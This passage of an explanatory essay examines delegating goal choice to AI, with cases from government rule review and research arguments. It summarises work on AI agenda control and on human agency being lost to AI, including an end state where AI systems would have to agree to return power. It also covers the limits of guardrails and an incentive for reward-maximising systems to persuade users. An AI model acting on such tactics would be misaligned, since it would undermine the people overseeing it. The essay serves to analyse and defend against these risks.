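An official who types only a few keywords, such as "train braking distance", leaves the model to choose whether the new rule should prevent more accidents, reduce costs for freight companies or bring American practice into line with another country's. This is filling in, because people choose the subject and the model supplies the purpose. The department could avoid much of the problem by deciding the purpose first and asking Gemini only to explain it.

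*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) argues that the department wants models to make the decisions. Zerzan lent this some support when he told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough". But staff would still edit each draft and the White House would review it, so the plan is better described as letting a model make the first decision and relying on people to catch its mistakes.

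Documented use is much smaller than the plan. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it hadn't yet published. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's suggestion that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim "a marketing thing".

### Plans in the Emirates and Albania

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates approved a new office to bring AI into lawmaking. Officials described a system that would connect the country's laws with court judgments and public services, track the laws' effects, and regularly suggest changes. They expected it to make lawmaking much faster. If it works as described, the country's leaders would still decide which changes to enact, but the system would look for problems across all the country's laws, whereas DOT's staff choose a topic first.

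In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister called Diella, which was meant to take over decisions on public contracts and keep them free of corruption. Diella was already helping people obtain official documents as a virtual assistant on the government's website. The decree that set up the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for what it did.

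Awarding a contract is partly a choice of goals, even when the state has already decided to build a road. Bids differ in price, speed, quality and local jobs, and whoever weighs these against one another decides what the state is trying to buy. People would keep that choice if a system applied weights set by parliament, but not if it picked the "best" bid on its own.

| Tool | What officials announced | Documented use | Degree of delegation | Who signs |
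|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetREX | Removing half of federal regulations | HUD staff reviewed its recommendations; no confirmed repeals | Filling in | The department, after White House review |
| DOT's use of Gemini | Drafting most of the text of new rules | One unpublished aviation draft, according to a staff member | Filling in | The department, after White House review |
| Emirati system | Regular suggestions for changing laws | None at the time of the announcement | Suggesting | The country's leaders |
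| Diella | Decisions on public contracts | Helping people obtain documents, at the time of the announcement | Picking and acting, if it awards contracts itself | The government, with Rama responsible for the system |

### Why officials want these tools

Governments accumulate rules faster than anyone reviews them. In 2023, ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, examined the use of algorithms to review rules. It notes that reviewing old rules keeps them relevant but can use a lot of an agency's resources. Software could find outdated or redundant rules, typing errors and broken cross-references. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that tagging regulations for meaning would also help officials find duplication.

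Few people would object to a tool that finds references to repealed laws. Staff can check such a reference in minutes, and correcting it doesn't harm anyone's interests. ACUS also considers using software to find rules that need clarifying or expanding. SweetREX's instructions, by contrast, told reviewers that the tool focused on deletions and that they should make any additions elsewhere.

One argument for these tools is that agencies can't meet ambitious targets by hand. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief lawyer, defended the creative use of AI as a logical way to advance the president's agenda in the limited time available. DOGE estimated in its slides that the tool would cut the time needed to draft the legal documents for one section from ten hours to half an hour. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the slides' assumptions about the time needed to review public comments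 were "wildly incorrect", since the process often took weeks even for rules that the department was trying to rush. If so, a good tool could save more time than DOGE claimed, but DOGE may also have misunderstood what the work involves.

Officials could add that a single tool applies the nine criteria to every rule in the same way, while a hundred lawyers would each apply them differently. This is an advantage if the tool is consistent, but DOGE hasn't published any test of how often SweetREX gives the same verdict when it reviews the same rule twice. Consistency also makes some errors worse, because a model that misinterprets a common phrase may recommend deleting every rule that contains it.

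Some Republicans in Congress want a more cautious version. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* describes a 2026 House bill under which an AI tool would look for redundant and outdated rules every year. Agencies would decide whether to act, and the sponsors say they don't want automatic cuts. As described, the tool would only suggest changes. Whether its role stayed that limited in practice would depend on details such as which option was the default and who had to write the three or four sentences.

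### The duty to give reasons

Ascher explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency must generally publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and justify its final decision in detail before it can change a binding rule. Courts can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so in practice the decision must be reasonable and the agency must explain it properly. A repeal generally has to meet the same standard as a new rule.

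In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, Goodwin and Salem argue that tools such as SweetREX make this duty hard to fulfil. An agency may not base a decision on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. If a commercial model's training data leads it to give weight to such a factor, the agency unknowingly relies on that factor too. The usual rules for buying commercial software don't let agencies insist on details of how a company trained its model, so Goodwin and Salem want the government to negotiate AI contracts individually, even though this takes longer.

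Officials can reply that a human drafter's thinking is hidden too. Goodwin and Salem acknowledge that courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds and instead look at how they made the decision. A lawyer who takes a model's suggestion, checks it against the statute and the evidence, and writes down reasons they actually hold has arguably done what the law requires. This reply works only if the lawyer does the checking. A reviewer who accepts a default deletion without writing anything has no reasons of their own to give a court, and an explanation the model generates afterwards would not supply them.

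Courts have not yet settled how much agencies may rely on a model when they write rules. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, treat it as a fundamental legal question whether agencies that develop rules with AI can satisfy the Act. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* quotes a report in which former officials warn that courts may overturn such rules. Litigation could take years, far longer than the months an agency might save on drafting.

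Court review is also a weak defence against mistakes on the scale DOGE had in mind. If the tool wrongly recommended deleting 2% of 100,000 rules and staff caught 90% of these errors, 200 mistaken repeals would still get through. Somebody would have to notice each one, have the money to sue, and do so before the missing rule caused harm, but if the rule prevented rare accidents, people might not notice the mistake until an accident happened.

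Critics also worry about accountability. In every case in the table, a person or a government is formally responsible. But a minister who signs hundreds of repeals can't know why the model chose each one, and a lawyer who had 20 minutes for each can say that superiors set the default. If governments published the prompt, the criteria and the tool's recommendations with each proposed repeal, the public could see which choices people made. The public learned about HUD's default only because an outside organisation asked for the records.

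## The general arguments for and against delegating goals

Some arguments about delegating goals depend on how well the model chooses, and others would apply even if it chose perfectly. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an argument would still hold if the model always picked the goal the person would have picked unaided.

Suppose Dana, who is 45, loses the shop job she has had for 20 years and asks a model what to do next. It tells her to retrain as a nurse, which she would have decided on her own after a month. Since she ends up with the same goal either way, a more accurate model wouldn't answer any objection to asking that still applies in her case. Any reason for asking that no longer applies depended on the model choosing differently from her.

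### Arguments in favour

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bad choices | People often choose goals badly or by default. A model could choose better. | People should sometimes let a model choose. |
| More options | People consider only a few goals. A model can consider many, including better ones. | A model's choice is likely to be better. |
| Cost of refusing | Choosing well takes time and expertise. Some people have little of either, and a model can supply both. | Refusing to delegate harms those people most. |
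| Mistaken standard | Some human choices are mistaken. A model that copies them copies the mistakes. | A model isn't wrong just because it differs from people. |

There is plenty of evidence that people choose badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes research showing that people settle for good-enough options, react to how a choice is worded, and misjudge high and low probabilities. Dana may have stayed in her shop for 20 years because she never thought about leaving. But a model that matched her unaided choices would have kept her there too, so this argument for delegating goals works only if the model would choose differently from her.

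The paper also gives a reason to be careful about calling choices bad. It favours resource rationality, which treats many apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Dana might have been too busy raising children to compare careers. A model that scored her choice only by its result, and left out the effort of making a better one, would overestimate how badly she had chosen.

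The argument that a model can consider more options also fails the test. If Dana would have picked nursing from the three careers she could think of, and the model matches that choice, considering 300 careers doesn't help. The model could help by showing her some of the others, but she could then still choose for herself, so the argument supports asking for suggestions more than delegating. The argument is stronger when there are too many options for anyone to read, as with the thousands of ideas a research system can generate, because people then need some way to shorten the list.

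The argument that people lose something by refusing to delegate is strongest when the model would choose exactly as the person would. Dana would save a month and end up with the same decision. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about driverless taxis, which would be useless to the public if passengers had to specify every action on the journey. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also accept that agents can give people more freedom, and mention one that helps a blind person use a busy staircase. But in both examples the agent helps with the means to a goal the person already has, since the passenger has chosen a destination and the blind person knows which floor they want.

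For goals, the argument is most convincing when people can't get other help. If Dana had savings, she could pay a careers adviser and take a month to think. If her rent were due on Friday, she might have to take the first job she found, so without the model she would be choosing in a hurry. However, people without other help also have the most to lose from a bad recommendation, because those with little expertise are less likely to notice it and those with little money find it harder to recover.

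The argument that human choice is the wrong standard can't pass the test, because it is a reason for models to differ from people. It has some force when people's choices rest on a misunderstanding, as some people's choices about resuscitation do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people adapt their preferences to what is available, including in oppressive or addictive environments.

This doesn't mean the model should decide instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for good assistance that the people affected negotiate and agree on. They think a good assistant would help a person facing a hard choice make an informed decision, without claiming to know which option is best.

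Supporters of delegation therefore can't promise Dana both that the model will correct her mistakes and that it will choose as she would.

### Arguments against

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | A life is valuable partly because the person living it directs it. Choosing goals is part of directing it. | Delegation loses something even when the result is good. |
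| Learning | People learn what they want by choosing. Someone who delegates chooses less. | Delegation leaves people knowing less about what they want. |
| Unformed preferences | People form many preferences while choosing. A model can't read a preference that doesn't exist yet. | Matching the person is sometimes impossible. |
| Accountability | Somebody should answer for a choice that affects others. A model can't, and the person who delegated didn't make the choice. | Delegation can leave nobody answerable. |
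| Correlated error | Different people make different mistakes. A model that many people share can make the same mistake for all of them. | Widespread delegation makes very large failures more likely. |

The argument from self-direction passes the test. Dana enrols on the same nursing course either way, but she makes the decision herself in only one case. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute, describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value.

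One reply is that people can direct their lives by deciding what to delegate. Someone who joins a religious order gives up many later choices, but joining may be the most self-directed thing they ever do. Some choices also matter more than others. Many people would feel that their life was less their own if an agent had picked their spouse, but few would feel that way about their toothpaste. The argument is therefore a good reason to be wary of delegating major goals, especially if the person can't easily take the decision back.

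An article in IPS Journal argues that much of what people do is about discovery, which will become rarer if they delegate every decision. During her month of thinking, Dana might have visited a hospital and found that she liked talking to patients but dreaded night shifts. A model could make the same decision for her without her learning this about herself.

This argument also passes the test, but if it is right, the test becomes harder to apply over time. After ten years of letting a model choose, Dana might have few settled views for it to match. But people can also learn from goals that others set, as children do from music lessons they never asked for. It is hard to say how large the loss would be. The UK trial of chatbot advice, for example, followed people for only two or three weeks.

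### Preferences that people form while choosing

The exact-match test assumes there is a fact about what Dana would have chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They argue that preferences aren't basic, and that people construct them from their values and reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three steps:

1. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as income, usefulness to others and time with family.
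2. They work out, where they can, how much of one is worth giving up for another.
3. They decide.

If Dana has never weighed income against time with her family, she may have no overall ranking for a model to discover. Even careful thought might not produce one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between risking poverty in a democratic country and living securely in a country without political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, but that doesn't make the options equal. If they were exactly equal, adding £100 to one of them would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't.

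A model can also create the preference it appears to match. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through their interactions with AI, so a measure based on satisfying preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. If a model spends an hour telling Dana why she should be a nurse, she may sincerely want to be one by the end. A researcher who asked her then would find that her preference matched the model's choice exactly. A fairer test would record the model's choice before they spoke and compare it with a decision Dana made without the model.

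Developers could encourage this kind of influence by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that a system designed to maximise its reward across many situations has an incentive to persuade its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. If such a system chose goals, it might recommend the ones it could most easily help people reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that have preferences about how to do each task but not about which task they are given, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

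The argument from unformed preferences is weaker in everyday matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people usually know how to weigh cost against quality when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip. People don't always mention these preferences, so an agent may still have to ask about them.

### Who answers for the choice

If Dana regrets becoming a nurse, she is the main person who suffers. Accountability matters more when a choice affects other people, as when an official decides which safety rules to repeal.

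A model isn't accountable just because it makes the same choice an official would. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness in court with a recording. Both may produce the same words, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. The paper also predicts that the model's choices will differ from the official's under pressure, in new situations and when objectives conflict, which is when accountability matters most.

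*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that a system doesn't need to be conscious to have limited legal standing, since companies and trusts already have it. The law uses this status to organise liability and hold assets together, and could do the same for AI systems. This might help victims get compensation. But a company acts through people whom a court can question about their reasons, while an AI system with a bank account might not.

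The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes keeping AI-mediated public decisions under identifiable human authority and making them transparent enough to contest. It also recommends that schools and universities teach people to use AI without giving up their own judgement. Under these conditions, an official could delegate a good deal and still be answerable, but signing off on the model's choices wouldn't be enough if the official approved them routinely.

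### Many people relying on one model

Suppose 1,000 people each choose a career, and each has a 10% chance of choosing one they will regret. If their mistakes are independent, the average number of bad choices is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5

so the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. Now suppose one model chooses for everyone, with a 10% chance of making a mistake that affects them all. The average is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 300.

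| Who chooses for the 1,000 people | Average number of bad choices | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each person, independently | 100 | 9.5 |
| Ten independent models, each choosing for 100 people | 100 | 95 |
| One model | 100 | 300 |
| One model that errs half as often | 50 | 218 |

The model in the last row is better than people on average, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 people will choose badly. Whether the better average is worth that risk depends on how harm grows with the number of mistakes. A town can probably help 100 people retrain, but 1,000 people with the same useless qualification might overwhelm its colleges. If each mistake did the same harm regardless of how many others there were, the model would be preferable.

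People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, since they read the same news and copy their friends. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's mistakes, the standard deviation becomes

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 999*r*))

and a correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 9.5 to about 31. Using several models reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes, and models that learned from similar text may not.

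Independent checks can catch a shared error. Mitchell and colleagues describe an incident in 1980 when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. An error about which goal to pursue may be harder to catch than a factual error like this one, because no instrument measures whether a goal is worth pursuing.

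Exact matching completely removes only one objection, correlated error. If the model chose what each of the 1,000 people would have chosen, their mistakes would be as varied as before. If it matched only the average person, their mistakes would still be correlated. Shared models may already be one reason why scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics.

### A formal model of lost agency

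The arguments so far treat each delegated choice separately. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to consider what happens to groups as delegation accumulates.

The central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members who can determine the group's decision whenever they agree. The coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three members.

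Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power of their own. Agenda control lets AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. The table applies these to the committee of five.

| Change to the committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions with only human members |
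|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people leave | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI systems join | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 |
| A model reduces 20 proposals to a shortlist of 3 | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

When the two AI systems join, every person keeps their vote, but coalitions of people acting without AI support fall from all of the minimal coalitions to one in seven. To detect such changes, Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

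Agenda control is harder to see. The voting figures in the last row are the same as before because they cover only the three shortlisted proposals. No group of members can adopt any of the other 17 without first getting the model to shortlist it. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, since people won't know about the options the AI has excluded.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be an AI system whose approval alone settles everything, but under the usual definition it could also be a jury of twelve that must be unanimous. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless one also knows who is in them.

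Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These claims about how AI systems and institutions would behave need separate evidence. The mathematics can describe the end state without showing that it is permanent or that anyone is heading for it.

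Boudreaux suggests watching for earlier warning signs, and stresses that the trend matters more than any single figure:

- how often people override AI recommendations
- how much time and space people have to decide
- how wide the AI's authority is, from one task to many

People would never need to override a model that matched them exactly, so a falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking it. An organisation could find out which by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is bad and seeing whether anyone objects.

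The coalition measures also record who has power but not how they use it. If two AI systems replaced two committee members and always voted as those people would have, every decision would be the same, but the measures would still count the change as a loss. Counting it that way makes sense to anyone who values self-direction. It is also a sensible precaution, because the AI systems' votes could later differ from those the people would have cast if the people changed their minds or a software update changed the models.

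Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing new models for their effects on human decision-making, which Boudreaux calls agency audits. For areas such as democratic government and military force, they suggest policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation. They also want organisations to check whether human decision-making could be restored if necessary.

### Against fully autonomous agents

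Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, propose a clearer limit. They grade systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. Higher up, it chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints people have set. They argue that nobody should develop systems at this level.

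To reach this conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news reports, then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more, but many risks grow too. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its owner and could also empty the account. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy could provide.

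Supporters argue that advanced AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. They also argue that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. This is reasonable if a partly controlled system could provide most of the same benefits, but the two sides disagree about whether it could.

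The analysis describes how risks could grow but doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level, so it can't show exactly where the risks outweigh the benefits. Agents also now routinely write code. The agents that spent six days on open research questions wrote and ran code throughout. The proposal's practical effect therefore comes from its constraints on what that code may do.

Like other scales of autonomy, this one is a poor guide to who chooses the goal. A ban on full autonomy would limit the damage an agent could do while pursuing a bad goal, but people could still let a simple chatbot choose their goals.

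### Prediction without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to build AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and very limited ability to act. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

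It would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. Ideally, the answer is an average over all the theories, which can be written as

P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer | theory)

where P(theory) is how plausible each theory is given the data. Suppose Dana asks whether she would still be a nurse in five years. One theory says that nurses leave mainly because of pay, has a 70% chance of being right, and gives her a 60% chance of staying. The other blames night shifts, has a 30% chance of being right, and gives her a 20% chance. The system would answer 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. It wouldn't tell her whether to apply.

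Averaging across theories keeps the system from relying entirely on one. It would also be useful in a guardrail, a second system that checks an agent's proposed actions. If some plausible theories predict serious harm, the estimated risk rises, and the guardrail can block the action. People would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) objects that a question-answering system is already an agent if it interacts with a lasting world, and that its actions are text. For example, an election forecast can change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if its prediction had no effect.

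*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a later and fuller reply, based on how developers train the system. It argues that if training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, the system has no direct incentive to influence events. The training data would also record most statements as claims that somebody made, so the system would treat a person's stated goals as evidence about that person rather than adopt them.

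The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They specify what the process for labelling claims must do but haven't supplied a finished method, so their argument is still about a design.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail such as Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. It also questions why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail is just as capable. Bengio and colleagues do say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They answer that companies may build agents despite the risks, and the world will then need some protection from them.

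*From AGI to ASI* also points to economic pressure to reduce human oversight, which favours autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues agree that competition pushes companies in this direction and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on rules if there is a safer way to get many of the same benefits.

Even a successful Scientist AI wouldn't stop people from delegating their goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking how to achieve something and carrying out the answers. Dana could also let the system choose a goal for her, even though it has none of its own, by asking which career she would choose and treating the prediction as her decision.

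### Delegating some stages and keeping others

*Agency in Humans and AI* defends a less restrictive arrangement, in which people set the goal and the constraints and the system works out how to achieve the goal. It accepts that this reduces human control and creates new risks. This works well for a taxi, because an address is precise and traffic law supplies many of the constraints. It works less well when people leave the goal vague or the constraints unstated, as with "help me get fit" or the gym booking.

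In science, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends using AI as a "co-scientist", with people keeping at least one stage of the work, such as specifying the problem, operating the instruments, running experiments or interpreting the results. But a laboratory could meet this condition by having people run the equipment while a model picked every question. Scientists who want to keep control of their goals would have to specify the problem themselves.

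The IPS Journal article argues for AI that advises people over AI that acts for them, partly because of how agents might bargain. Most people are reluctant to refuse every compromise, because they care about their reputation and lack the nerve, but a company could train an agent that never gives way. If both sides used such an agent, the agents would push the negotiation towards a breakdown that neither side wanted. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but the person could reject the advice. Agents that bargained exactly as their owners do would avoid this danger, but a company that wanted an advantage would have little reason to build one.

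People who only take advice from an AI keep the final decision, but they are still exposed to agenda control. Boudreaux says he lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Dana could do the same by writing down the careers that interest her before she opens the chat.
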